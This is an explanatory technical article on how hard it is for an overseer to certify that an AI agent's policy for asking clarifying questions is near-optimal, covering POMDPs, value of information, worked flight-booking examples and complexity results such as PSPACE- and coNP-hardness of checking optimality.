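# How far an overseer can certify that an AI agent's policy for requesting information is near-optimal

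## What does it mean to certify a policy for asking questions?

A query policy is a rule that determines, after any history of questions and answers, whether an AI agent asks another question, which question it asks, or whether it stops and acts. An assistant that books flights follows such a rule, even if nobody wrote it down, when it stops asking about budgets and departure times and buys a ticket. It buys the wrong ticket if it asks too little, and uses up the time the user hoped to save if it asks too much. The best policy lies somewhere in between, and people who deploy such agents have reason to want to know how far a given agent falls short of it.

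The overseer is the person or program that must decide, with limited computation, whether to accept a claim such as "this agent's policy is within 0.05 of the best possible". A certificate is evidence for the claim that the overseer can check with the resources it has. Transcripts alone make poor certificates. An agent that asked one question and then bought the right ticket may have been lucky. The claim also covers the whole policy, including what the agent would have done after answers it never received.

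### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of sequential decisions in which the true state is hidden and observations give only evidence about it. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and a reward for each action in each state. For an agent that asks questions, the hidden state is usually what the user wants, an observation is an answer, and the rewards are the value of the final action and a penalty for each question. The same model applies to assistants built on large language models. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information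 Reasoning*, start from a cooperative game between user and assistant and turn it into a POMDP by fixing a model of how the user replies.

The agent's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything it has observed so far. Suppose it gives state s the probability b(s), asks question q and receives answer o. Bayes' rule then yields the new belief:

b′(s) = p(o | s, q) · b(s) / p(o | b, q)

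The term p(o | s, q) comes from the answer model, which gives the assumed probability of each answer to each question in each hidden state. The denominator is the probability of answer o under the old belief, and it makes the new probabilities sum to one. As Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out, an agent that knows its current belief gains nothing by remembering anything else from its past, so a policy can equally well be a rule that maps beliefs to actions.

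Asking someone which flight they prefer usually doesn't change their preference. Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary study this special case in *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes*, where actions reveal information about a fixed hidden state without changing it. They give medical diagnosis, database querying and eliciting a customer's preferences as examples. In their version, each question has a cost, a horizon limits the number of steps, and a "stop" action ends the process with a reward that depends on the final belief. For an assistant, the natural reward for stopping is the expected payoff of the best act under that belief.

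Sabbadin and colleagues represent a policy as a tree, with a question at each inner node, a branch for each answer and a stop at each leaf. The policy's value is its expected total reward, net of the cost of its questions, and one computes it backwards from the leaves. The value of a leaf is its stopping reward. The value of a question is the average of the values below it, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, minus the cost of asking. This is hard to compute for large trees, and a tree with ten possible answers to each question and twelve questions in a row can have a trillion leaves.

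When every question costs the same amount c, the policy's value simplifies to the expected payoff of the final act minus c times the expected number of questions. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) states this as a theorem. Its "questions" are simulations that a program runs before it picks a move in a game, but the mathematics also applies to questions put to a person.

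### A running example

A user wants either a morning or an evening flight, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. Booking the right flight pays 1 and booking the wrong one pays 0. A question costs 0.05, each answer is correct with probability 0.8 independently of the others, and the assistant may ask at most three times. (The independence is easier to believe if the assistant consults three sources, say the user, a colleague and an old booking, than if it puts one question three times to the same tired person.)

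Acting at once is worth 0.50. Asking once and following the answer is worth 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

We find the best policy by working backwards. Since all answers are equally reliable, the belief depends only on how far one answer leads the other. At a tie, each flight has probability 0.5. The leading flight has probability 0.8 with a lead of one, and 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94 with a lead of two.

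1. After two answers, one question remains. If the answers disagree, acting pays 0.50 and asking pays 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the assistant should ask. If they agree, a third answer cannot overturn the lead and would only cost 0.05, so it should act, with an expected payoff of 0.94.
2. After one answer, acting pays 0.80. A further answer agrees with it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and disagrees with probability 0.32. Asking is therefore worth 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.83, and the assistant should ask.
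3. Before any answer, asking is worth 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78, against 0.50 for acting.

So the optimal policy asks until one answer leads by two or three questions are spent, and the optimal value, the highest that any policy reaches, is 0.78. Policies that fix the number of questions in advance do worse:

| Policy | Chance of the right act | Expected questions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
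| Always ask once | 0.800 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Always ask twice | 0.800 | 2 | 0.700 |
| Always ask three times | 0.896 | 3 | 0.746 |
| Ask until a lead of two, at most three times | 0.896 | 2.32 | 0.780 |

The optimal policy books the right flight exactly as often as the policy that always asks three questions. It earns more because it skips the third question whenever the answer could not change which flight it books.

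Cassandra and colleagues found a rule of the same form in a problem that has since become a standard test case. A person faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward, and can accept a small penalty to listen, which indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Cassandra and colleagues computed a policy that listens until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When they made the tiger less dangerous, the computed policy listened only once, and when they made it less dangerous still, the policy did not listen at all. In the flight example, the best policy also asks fewer questions as the penalty for each one rises. It asks once when the penalty is above about 0.073 and not at all when it is above 0.30.

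### The value of information, and why one step of lookahead falls short

Few agents plan backwards through the whole tree. The common shortcut is to price one question at a time by its value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing, an idea that goes back to Schlaifer in 1959. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best act under belief b, and let b_y be the belief after answer y. Then

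VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b)

A question's value is how well the agent could do after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus how well it could do by acting now. The agent subtracts the penalty for asking each question and asks the one with the highest net value, if that value is positive. Otherwise it commits to an act.

Before costs, the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway (*Search as Computation Allocation*, 2026). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reach the same result by convexity. The expected payoff of a fixed act is linear in the agent's belief, so the expected payoff of the best act is a maximum of linear functions and hence convex. Its average over possible answers therefore cannot fall below its value at the current belief. Their proof assumes that the answers follow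 the probabilities the agent uses to update its belief, and that asking doesn't change the available acts or their payoffs.

Suppose the booking assistant follows the one-step rule. The first question raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.80, for a net value of 0.25, so it asks. Suppose the answer is "morning". If it asked again and heard "morning", it would book the morning flight with more confidence. If it heard "evening", the evidence would be tied and either flight would have an expected payoff of 0.50, so it could still book the morning flight. Because neither answer would give it a reason to switch flights, a second question would leave the expected payoff at 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80. The net value of asking again is therefore −0.05, and the assistant stops with a policy worth 0.75.

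The mistake is the 0.50. After a tie, the assistant can ask a third time instead of booking, which makes the tied position worth 0.75. *Search as Computation Allocation* distinguishes the "myopic" value of a step, which assumes that the agent stops right afterwards, from its "dynamic" value, which includes all the later choices that the step opens up. For the second flight question, the myopic net value is −0.05 and the dynamic net value is 0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a one-step estimate in their assistant because exact planning is intractable, and they call the estimate "tractable but myopic".

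Hay and colleagues show that whenever the one-step rule recommends asking a question, the optimal policy asks one too, so the rule's only possible error about whether to continue is what they call a "tendency to stop too early". They also prove that stopping is optimal if the rule recommends stopping now and in every situation that further questions could lead to. The flight example violates this condition after the first answer, because another question can lead to a tie, where the one-step rule recommends asking. An overseer can check that no single question is worth asking with one step of arithmetic, but checking this condition means looking at every belief that more questions could produce, and there may be a great many of those.

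### The two halves of a certificate

The optimality gap of a policy is the optimal value minus the policy's value. For the one-step assistant it is 0.78 − 0.75 = 0.03. A policy is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, if its gap is at most a stated ε, so the one-step assistant passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.02. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) instead measures the shortfall as a fraction of the optimal value, which for the assistant is about 4 percent. In what follows, ε is an absolute amount in the same units as the payoff.

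A certificate needs a lower bound L on the value of the agent's policy and an upper bound U on the optimal value. The policy's value is then at most U − L below optimal, so the overseer can accept the claim that it is within ε of optimal if U − L ≤ ε.

The lower bound concerns one policy, and the overseer can often get it by running the agent against simulated users drawn from the model and averaging the results. In the flight example, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 20,000 simulated conversations are enough to give 95 percent confidence that the average overstates the true value by no more than 0.01. A larger tree does not require more conversations if total rewards stay within the same range.

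The upper bound must hold for every policy, including those nobody has written down. With three questions allowed, the flight example has 1,446 deterministic policies, counting every way to ask or book after every history. Allowing a fourth question raises the count above two million, and a fifth raises it above four trillion, even though the agent can only repeat the same question. Backward calculation avoids listing the policies because it only compares asking with acting at each belief. It was easy here because the fifteen histories lead to just seven beliefs. In general, the number of beliefs also grows exponentially with the horizon.

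Comparing a policy with others can show that its gap from the optimal policy is at least some amount, but it cannot supply the upper bound. Suppose an overseer tests the one-step assistant against assistants that always ask zero, one, two or three questions. It ties with the best of them, at 0.75, and looks excellent. Dong and colleagues ran this sort of comparison, against fixed numbers of questions and against agents that ask until their confidence passes a threshold, and it is a sensible way to choose among methods. In this example, an assistant that asked until it was 90 percent confident would follow the optimal policy, because its confidence is 0.80 at a lead of one and 0.94 at a lead of two. Including that assistant would reveal the one-step assistant's gap of 0.03, which the test against fixed numbers of questions does not detect.

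Perfect information always gives a crude upper bound, because no policy can do better than an agent that learns the hidden state without having to ask, which earns 1 in the flight example. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses this idea to bound the benefit of an optimal sequence of computations, with the one-step value of information as the lower bound and the value of perfect information as the upper bound. For the one-step assistant, U = 1 and L = 0.75 certify a gap of at most 0.25. An overseer who requires a gap of at most 0.05 must therefore withhold approval, even though the policy meets that requirement. Certification may fail because the bound is loose and not because the policy is bad, which is why so much effort goes into tightening U.

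The value of perfect information also limits how many questions an optimal agent asks. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number is at most that value divided by the cost of a question. In the flight example, the bound is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. It is loose, because the best policy with no cap on questions waits for a lead of two, asks 2.94 questions on average and is worth about 0.794. Still, an overseer who saw an agent average more than ten questions in this problem could rule out optimality without doing any planning.

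The upper bound also depends on which policies the assistant's policy is compared with. Lusena and colleagues distinguish policies that respond to the whole history of observations from policies that see only the latest observation, or the latest observation and the time. In the flight example, an assistant that remembered only its latest answer and the number of questions asked so far could reach at most 0.765. (It does so by stopping if the first answer is "morning" and continuing if it is "evening", so that it can infer the first answer from the question count.) A certificate that compared a policy only with policies limited in these ways would be a weaker claim. Here "every policy" means every policy that may use the full history.

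### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity theory makes "limited computation" precise by measuring how the work grows with the length of a problem's description. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube, and it formally represents what an overseer can feasibly compute. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked that quickly. For example, deciding whether 200 exams fit into ten time slots without a clash is in NP, because a proposed timetable is easy to check even though finding one may be very hard. coNP is the class in which every "no" has a short proof that can be checked that quickly. Deciding whether it is true that no timetable works is in coNP, because a single working timetable proves the answer is "no". When no timetable works, nobody knows a general way to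 prove it briefly.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, which requires a good reply to everything the opponent might do. PSPACE contains P, NP and coNP. Researchers widely believe that it is larger than all three, but nobody has proved even that it differs from P, as Lusena and colleagues note. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

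One half of a certificate, such as "some policy is worth at least 0.78", resembles an NP claim, since one can prove it by exhibiting the policy. The other half, such as "no policy is worth more than 0.78", resembles a coNP claim, since one better policy would refute it and it has no obvious short proof. The resemblance is imperfect because the policy to be exhibited may be a tree too large to write down or check. The agent's choices also alternate with answers it does not control, as a player's moves alternate with an opponent's, so PSPACE is the class that comes up most in hardness results for query policies.

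### What the overseer knows

The model consists of the initial belief, the answer model, the payoffs and the costs. The policy may be an explicit tree or a program that produces the next question when run. An overseer may have the model, the policy, both, or neither.

If the overseer has both the model and the agent's policy, as in the flight example, every quantity above has a definite value, and the only remaining difficulty is computing it. If the overseer has the model but can only run the agent, not inspect it, the lower bound becomes a statistical estimate. The upper bound is unaffected because it does not depend on the agent's policy.

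An overseer who has the policy but not the model can see what the agent would ask after any answer but doesn't know how often that answer would be right. Until it learns this, it can calculate neither bound. Deployed assistants ordinarily have models that differ from reality. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this gap into their experiments by giving the assistant an internal model of the user that differs from the simulated user who replies.

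An overseer who has neither the model nor the policy has only records of past conversations and their outcomes. If the records include payoffs and costs, and future users resemble past ones, the average payoff minus costs estimates the value of the agent's policy. The upper bound is harder to estimate from records, because they contain answers only to the questions the agent asked, and a better policy might have asked different ones.

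## Is checking a query policy as hard as finding the best one?

An overseer can estimate a query policy's value with little computation, but in the worst case, showing that no other policy does better is as hard as planning from scratch, even when the policy being checked is one line long. So the overseer can't always leave the hard planning to the agent and only check the result, as they could with an exam timetable, which is much easier to check than to draw up.

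### Finding a good enough policy

Complexity theorists usually study planning as a yes-or-no problem called policy existence, which is the problem of deciding whether a given POMDP has a policy worth at least some number v. A program that solves this problem can also narrow down the optimal value by binary search on v. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that policy existence is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot see the state, may use its whole history, and has a horizon no longer than the number of states. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, worked out how the complexity class changes with what the agent observes, what kind of policy it may use, and how compactly the problem is written down.

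The policy existence problem is in PSPACE because a program can work backwards through the tree of histories one branch at a time, storing only the current branch and the running totals along it. With twelve questions in a row, it never holds more than twelve levels in memory, however many answers each question has. The program still visits every leaf, so this method saves no time.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is also PSPACE-hard by translating logical formulas into POMDPs. The formulas have the form "there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of y₁, there is a value of x₂ such that, for every value of y₂, and so on, all of these clauses hold". Each clause is a list of variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. Such a formula describes a game in which one player sets the x's, an opponent sets the y's, and the first player wins if every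 clause holds. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In outline, the POMDP plays this game as follows:

1. Chance picks one clause at random and hides the choice from the agent.
2. The agent sets x₁, sees a coin toss that sets y₁, sets x₂, and continues until every variable has a value.
3. The agent receives 1 if the hidden clause holds and 0 if it does not.

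If the formula is true, the agent can follow the winning strategy and is certain to receive 1. If it is false, then whatever the agent does, some sequence of coin tosses leaves a clause unsatisfied. There is a nonzero probability that those tosses come up and that clause is picked, so the agent's expected reward is below 1. Some policy therefore has an expected reward of at least 1 exactly when the formula is true.

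A coin can replace the opponent because a threshold of 1 allows no failures. The clause must also be hidden, because an agent that could see it would only have to satisfy that clause instead of all of them at once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that planning takes only polynomial time when the state is fully visible. The POMDP stays small because its hidden state records only the chosen clause, whether any variable has satisfied it yet, and which variable comes next. In *Erratum*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give the horizon as 2n + 2 steps for a formula with n variables.

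A small example shows the source of the difficulty. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" both hold only if x and y differ. An agent that sees the coin toss for y first can set x to the opposite value and earn 1. An agent that must set x first earns 0.75 on average, because one clause always holds and the other holds half the time. With many variables, each choice has to account for every later toss and every clause, and nobody knows a general way to find such choices without searching exponentially many combinations.

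### When the agent can only ask questions

Planning is not necessarily easier for an agent that only asks questions, such as a booking assistant, than for one that changes the world by setting variables. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) showed this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, using a problem they call state disambiguation, in which an agent may ask at most N questions about a fixed hidden state. Each possible answer fits some states and rules out the others. If several answers fit the true state, the agent receives one of them at random, with equal probability. The agent earns a payoff, which may differ from state to state, only if the answers leave a single possible state.

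Their example is a robot at the edge of a gap that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, each with probability 1/3. Climbing down a staircase pays 2, jumping over a hole pays 1 and walking away pays 0, but the wrong manoeuvre destroys the robot. So it walks away unless it is certain. It has three tests:

| Test | "Yes" fits | "No" fits |
|---|---|---|
| Am I inside a building? | staircase | anything |
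| Do I hear a dropped object land? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can I walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | anything |

With time for one test, the robot should ask whether it is inside a building, since no other single test can identify the gap. This is worth 1/3. With time for two tests, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears the object land, it should then ask whether it is inside a building, and otherwise it should try to walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while every plan that starts with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3. Running the building test twice doesn't help, because the robot is still in the same place. The one-step rule gives dropping an object a value of zero, so it would choose the building test first and end up with 1/3.

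Conitzer and Sandholm proved state disambiguation PSPACE-hard by translating another version of the formula game into it. In this version, coin tosses set the y's, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can satisfy the formula with probability at least 1/2. The hidden states include one for each clause and a special state b. Each variable xᵢ has two questions, one for setting it to true and one for setting it to false. If b is the true state, either question has two possible answers, which stand for the two values of yᵢ. The answer rules out every clause that the values of xᵢ and yᵢ satisfy. After n questions, the agent has identified b exactly when it has satisfied all the clauses. Some further states with enormous payoffs make the agent take the variables in order, because an agent that departs from the order risks failing to identify one of these states.

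Planning is still PSPACE-hard even when the hidden state never changes and the agent only asks queries. The random answers take the opponent's role. The hardness does not depend on an uneven prior, since Conitzer and Sandholm show that every instance is equivalent to one in which all states are equally likely, and also to one in which identifying any state gives the same reward.

The all-or-nothing payoff describes any agent for which a wrong act is ruinous and doing nothing is safe. A large enough finite penalty, like an infinite one, makes the robot walk away whenever it has any doubt left, and it takes only polynomial space to write down.

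State disambiguation, in which questions carry no penalty and only certainty is rewarded, is already a purely epistemic problem. Sabbadin and colleagues concluded from this that policy existence for purely epistemic problems is PSPACE-complete when answers are noisy and the horizon is short. Knowing that questions leave the world unchanged therefore does not make planning easier in the worst case.

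### Why deterministic answers help

The problem gets easier when the hidden state determines the answer to every question. Sabbadin and colleagues proved that policy existence is then NP-complete, because the policy tree cannot grow very large.

Suppose a traveller has one of 1,000 possible sets of preferences, and the assistant can ask 30 different yes-or-no questions. If answers are noisy, the same traveller might give any sequence of answers, so the tree for a policy that asks all 30 questions has 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion. If answers are deterministic, each set of preferences leads down exactly one path, so at most 1,000 leaves are reachable. In general, no level of the tree can have more reachable nodes than there are possible states.

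The tree doesn't need to be very deep either. Repeating a question produces the same answer, so an optimal policy never needs to ask the same question twice on any path, and with 30 questions available, no path needs more than 30. The policy therefore needs at most about 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 nodes, and an overseer can compute its value exactly by working backwards from the leaves. A policy worth at least v is thus a short proof that such a policy exists, which is what membership in NP requires.

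Finding that policy can still be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm show this with a version of the problem in which only one state, b, gives any reward. With each question, the agent asks whether the true state lies in a set that does not contain b. When b is the true state, every answer is "no", and each "no" rules out one set. The agent can confirm b within N questions only if N of the sets together cover all the other states. Finding N such sets is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A doctor who wants to rule out every alternative diagnosis with as few tests as possible faces the same problem.

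### Estimating the value of a given policy

Now suppose that someone hands the overseer a finished policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent simulated runs misses the policy's true value by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the overseer needs

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 runs.

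In the flight example, total rewards range from −0.15, for a wrong booking after three questions, to 1, for a right booking after none. This wider range raises the number of runs needed to about 976. That number does not depend on the size of the tree, because each run follows only one path through it.

Computing the value exactly is harder. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that calculating the exact value of a policy with a short description is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of a randomised program's possible runs end in "yes". This can require distinguishing a proportion of exactly one half from one that is larger by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which no feasible number of simulations can do. An overseer who tolerates an error of 0.05 doesn't need such precision, so this half of the certificate takes little computation.

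### Why even a one-line policy is hard to check

The other half of the certificate, the claim that no policy does better, is the hard part to check. The following argument is derived from the hardness results above, but those papers do not state it as a theorem.

For any planning problem and any number v, we can add an option at the start that lets the agent stop immediately and receive v. If the agent does anything else, it loses this option. We then consider the policy "take v".

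- Its value is exactly v, and the overseer needs no simulations to know this.
- Every policy that turns down the offer is a policy for the original problem, with the same value as before.
- So "take v" is optimal exactly when no policy for the original problem is worth more than v.

An overseer with a fast general method for checking whether "take v" is optimal could therefore use it to solve policy existence. To find out whether some policy is worth at least 0.78, the overseer would set v slightly below 0.78 and see whether "take v" fails the check. A small enough gap always exists, because two different policy values cannot be arbitrarily close in a problem of a given size. Since policy existence is PSPACE-hard, checking is PSPACE-hard too. With deterministic answers, deciding whether some policy beats v is NP-complete and deciding whether none does is coNP-complete, so checking is coNP-hard.

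In the flight example, suppose the airline offers the assistant a voucher worth v that it can take only before asking anything. Taking the voucher is optimal at v = 0.78, where it ties with the best way of asking, but not at v = 0.77. This policy is equally transparent in both cases, and the overseer has to know the optimal value of the original problem to tell them apart.

The voucher offer has to lapse, because otherwise the assistant could ask twice and take the voucher whenever the answers disagreed. With v = 0.78, this policy would be worth about 0.79, so taking the voucher at once would no longer be optimal, even though no policy in the original problem is worth more than 0.78. Because the offer lapses, the model must include a visible marker that changes once the offer is gone. The new problem is therefore not quite purely epistemic, although the user's preferences stay fixed.

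Even a complete understanding of the agent doesn't remove this obstacle. An overseer understands "take v" completely and can predict everything it will ever do, but still lacks knowledge about all the other policies and can't get it by inspecting the agent.

The argument also limits written certificates. If every optimal query policy had a short, quickly checked proof of its optimality, the checking problem would be in NP, and because it is PSPACE-hard, NP would equal PSPACE. With deterministic answers, short proofs for all cases would make NP equal to coNP. Nobody has ruled out either equality, but few complexity theorists believe that either holds. The limit applies to fixed proofs of exact optimality, so it leaves open what an overseer could achieve by questioning whoever supplies the proof or by accepting a policy slightly worse than the best one.

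### Published results on checking

Researchers have written much more about finding policies than about checking them, but several results are similar to the argument above. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* uses a similar technique for a different purpose. It calculates the best performance of any small policy by binary search over a series of new POMDPs, each of which adds an initial state to the original.

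Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some optimal plan begins by testing a given option. They ask only about the first test because a complete plan can be exponentially large. In their example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, for gold, silver or copper, and has five units of time for testing them. Its best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if that test is positive and for copper if it is negative. The problem is NP-hard even if each option allows at most one test, which reveals its value, and every value is −1, 0 or 1. They leave open whether the general version is PSPACE-complete. An overseer who reads a transcript may therefore be unable to confirm even that the agent's first question was a good one.

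A skipped question raises a related difficulty, because the agent implicitly claims that the answer wouldn't have changed its choice. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies when a system can do without one of its inputs and still have the same set of best actions in every situation. For a single decision, checking this is coNP-complete if a compact circuit computes the payoffs, even with only two actions. The requirement is stricter than the one an overseer of query policies needs, since it allows no loss in any situation, however rare. (Simas used generative AI to draft candidate proofs, which he then checked and edited, and a proof assistant has verified only parts of the work.)

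With several players, the complexity of checking can again reach PSPACE. *Boolean Observation Games* (2022) shows that it is PSPACE-complete to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium in one version of a game about what players observe. This resembles checking optimality because it means confirming that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) proves that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard for agents that try to visit as wide a range of states as possible. The paper expresses doubt that checking a policy is much easier, but leaves the question to future work.

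### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness theorem describes how the work grows with problem size across a whole family of problems, so it doesn't give the running time for one assistant with twelve questions. Lusena and colleagues make the same point about their own negative results, which rule out a fast algorithm that does well on every POMDP but leave open the possibility of one that is close to optimal on many.

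The instances in the proofs are also unusual. In Conitzer and Sandholm's construction with ten x's and ten y's, the states that enforce the order of the questions are each worth 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) times as much as b. No travel assistant faces differences in value that large. An overseer therefore can't infer from the theorem that its own problem is hard. Realistic problems aren't necessarily easy, though, since hard instances may exist without such features.

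The flight example remains easy even if the assistant may ask 30 times. The more than two billion possible histories produce only 61 different beliefs, one for each possible lead, so the overseer can find the exact optimum in a fraction of a second and check any voucher against it.

Simas gives an example in which structure makes a seemingly enormous check feasible. He took a classifier that recognises handwritten digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all of its decisions on 510 test images, but it needed fifteen to cover all 4¹⁶ possible inputs (about 4.3 billion). The classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could establish this by comparing its leaves with one another instead of going through every input. If he had relied on the test images alone, four necessary blocks would have seemed dispensable.

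An overseer may also be able to avoid computing the optimum if a simpler upper bound, such as the value achievable with perfect information, is close enough to the policy's value. The perfect-information bound is easy to compute when the overseer can list the hidden states and knows the payoffs. It becomes harder when the payoffs are not fixed. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether, for some choice of non-negative payoffs, perfect information could multiply an agent's payoff by at least a given factor.

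### Comparing the policy with fewer alternatives

The overseer could instead require only that the agent's policy be the best of some restricted kind. Memoryless policies, which use only the latest observation, and time-dependent policies, which also use the time, are short tables of actions. The overseer can compute their exact value by tracking the probability of each hidden state from one step to the next, without following separate histories. Policy existence is therefore in NP for both kinds, and it is also NP-complete.

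Policies with short descriptions that may use the full history lie in between. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of them is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that an NP search can solve with the help of a solver for PP problems. The search proposes a small policy, and the solver computes its exact value.

The "take v" argument also applies in each of these settings, because "take v" is memoryless and very short. The right-hand column of the table follows from this argument.

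| Policies under comparison | Does any policy beat v? | Is "take v" optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, noisy answers | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full history, only questions, deterministic answers | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Memoryless or time-dependent | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Short descriptions | NP^PP-complete | coNP^PP-complete |
| Any, with the state fully visible | P-complete | P-complete |

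Restricting the comparison lowers the complexity class, but the overseer still has no fast general check in any row where the state is hidden. In the coNP rows, a policy that falls short can be refuted by a short proof, which is a better policy whose value the overseer can compute exactly. No general way is known to produce a short proof that a policy is optimal.

Randomisation adds a further complication. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) examines policies that have a fixed amount of memory and may choose their actions at random, in problems that have no final step and give later rewards less weight. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard and in PSPACE. It is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem that nobody has shown to be in NP.

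The weaker comparison can also change whether an overseer approves a policy. In the flight example, the assistant that asks once falls 0.015 short of the best policy that remembers only the latest answer and the number of questions asked, and 0.03 short of the best policy with full memory. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.02 would approve the assistant under the first comparison and reject it under the second.

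Comparing the agent's policy only with policies that have short descriptions weakens the guarantee least in practice. Any deployable agent is a program of limited size, and a user couldn't use a better policy that was too long to write down. An overseer could reasonably settle for a guarantee that no program of, say, a million lines would do better, but no short, quickly checkable proof of even this guarantee is known in general.

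## Does it help to accept a policy that is only near-optimal?

Accepting a near-optimal policy barely helps in the worst case. Distinguishing an optimal policy from one that earns only a few percent of the optimum is PSPACE-hard, and if the agent can act forever, no algorithm can always do it. The main exception is an agent whose later rewards count for less. Allowing a small error then makes an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable, though solving it usually takes a very long time.

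### Fractions and fixed amounts

An overseer can state its tolerance as a fraction of the optimal value or as a fixed amount. In the flight example, where the optimal value is 0.78, a tolerance of 5 percent allows a gap of 0.039, so the one-step assistant passes with its gap of 0.03. If the user also pays a fee of 0.75 whatever the assistant does, the optimal value falls to 0.03 and the one-step assistant's value falls to 0. The gap is now 100 percent of the optimal value, although the assistant behaves as before and the gap is still 0.03.

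A tolerance set as a fixed amount, by contrast, depends on the units of reward. If an algorithm came within 0.05 of the optimum on every problem, whatever the size of the rewards, then multiplying all rewards by 1,000, running it, and dividing the result by 1,000 would give an answer within 0.00005. Lusena and colleagues use this rescaling to show that, when rewards are non-negative and have no fixed upper limit, a fast algorithm for estimating the optimal value to within a fixed amount exists exactly when fast algorithms exist for every fractional tolerance, however small. A fixed tolerance is therefore a weaker requirement than near-exactness only if rewards have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

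Estimating the optimal value, which the overseer needs for its upper bound, is also a different task from producing a good policy, which the agent needs. For policies that use the full history, Lusena and colleagues study only the estimate, because a policy written out as a tree can be exponentially large, and a fast algorithm has no time to write it down. An agent could still be a short program that picks the next question quickly. But if such a program were near-optimal, the overseer could run it against simulated users and average the results to get the estimate. Fast near-optimal agents for every problem would therefore let randomised algorithms estimate every optimal value quickly.

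### How hard approximation is

Lusena and colleagues worked out how hard approximation is for several kinds of agent. In the table, "any constant factor" includes very loose ones, such as accepting 1 percent of the optimum.

| What the agent observes | Policies under comparison | Horizon | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Time-dependent | Limited | Fast within any constant factor only if P = NP |
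| Part of the state | Memoryless | Limited or unlimited | Fast within any constant factor only if P = NP |
| Part of the state | Time-dependent | Limited | Fast within any constant factor only if P = NP |
| Part of the state | Full history | Limited | Fast within any constant factor only if P = PSPACE |
| Part of the state | Time-dependent or full history | Unlimited, average reward per step | No algorithm, fast or slow |
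| The whole state | Memoryless | Limited | P-hard within a fixed amount |
| The whole state, compactly described | Memoryless | Limited | EXP-hard within a fixed amount |

The proof for memoryless policies is the simplest. The process goes through a logical formula clause by clause, and the agent chooses a value for each variable it meets. The agent sees only the variable's name, so a memoryless policy must give a variable the same value every time it appears. The policy earns 20 if all the clauses hold and 1 otherwise. Suppose an algorithm always found a policy that earns at least a tenth of the optimum. If the formula is satisfiable, the optimum is 20, so the algorithm would have to return a policy that earns at least 2. Only a policy that satisfies every clause earns that much, so the algorithm would find a satisfying assignment, which is NP-hard.

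Even finding a policy that matches the average is hard. Suppose the reward is instead 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 otherwise. If a satisfying assignment exists, the average reward over all memoryless policies is above 0, and only policies that encode a satisfying assignment reach that average.

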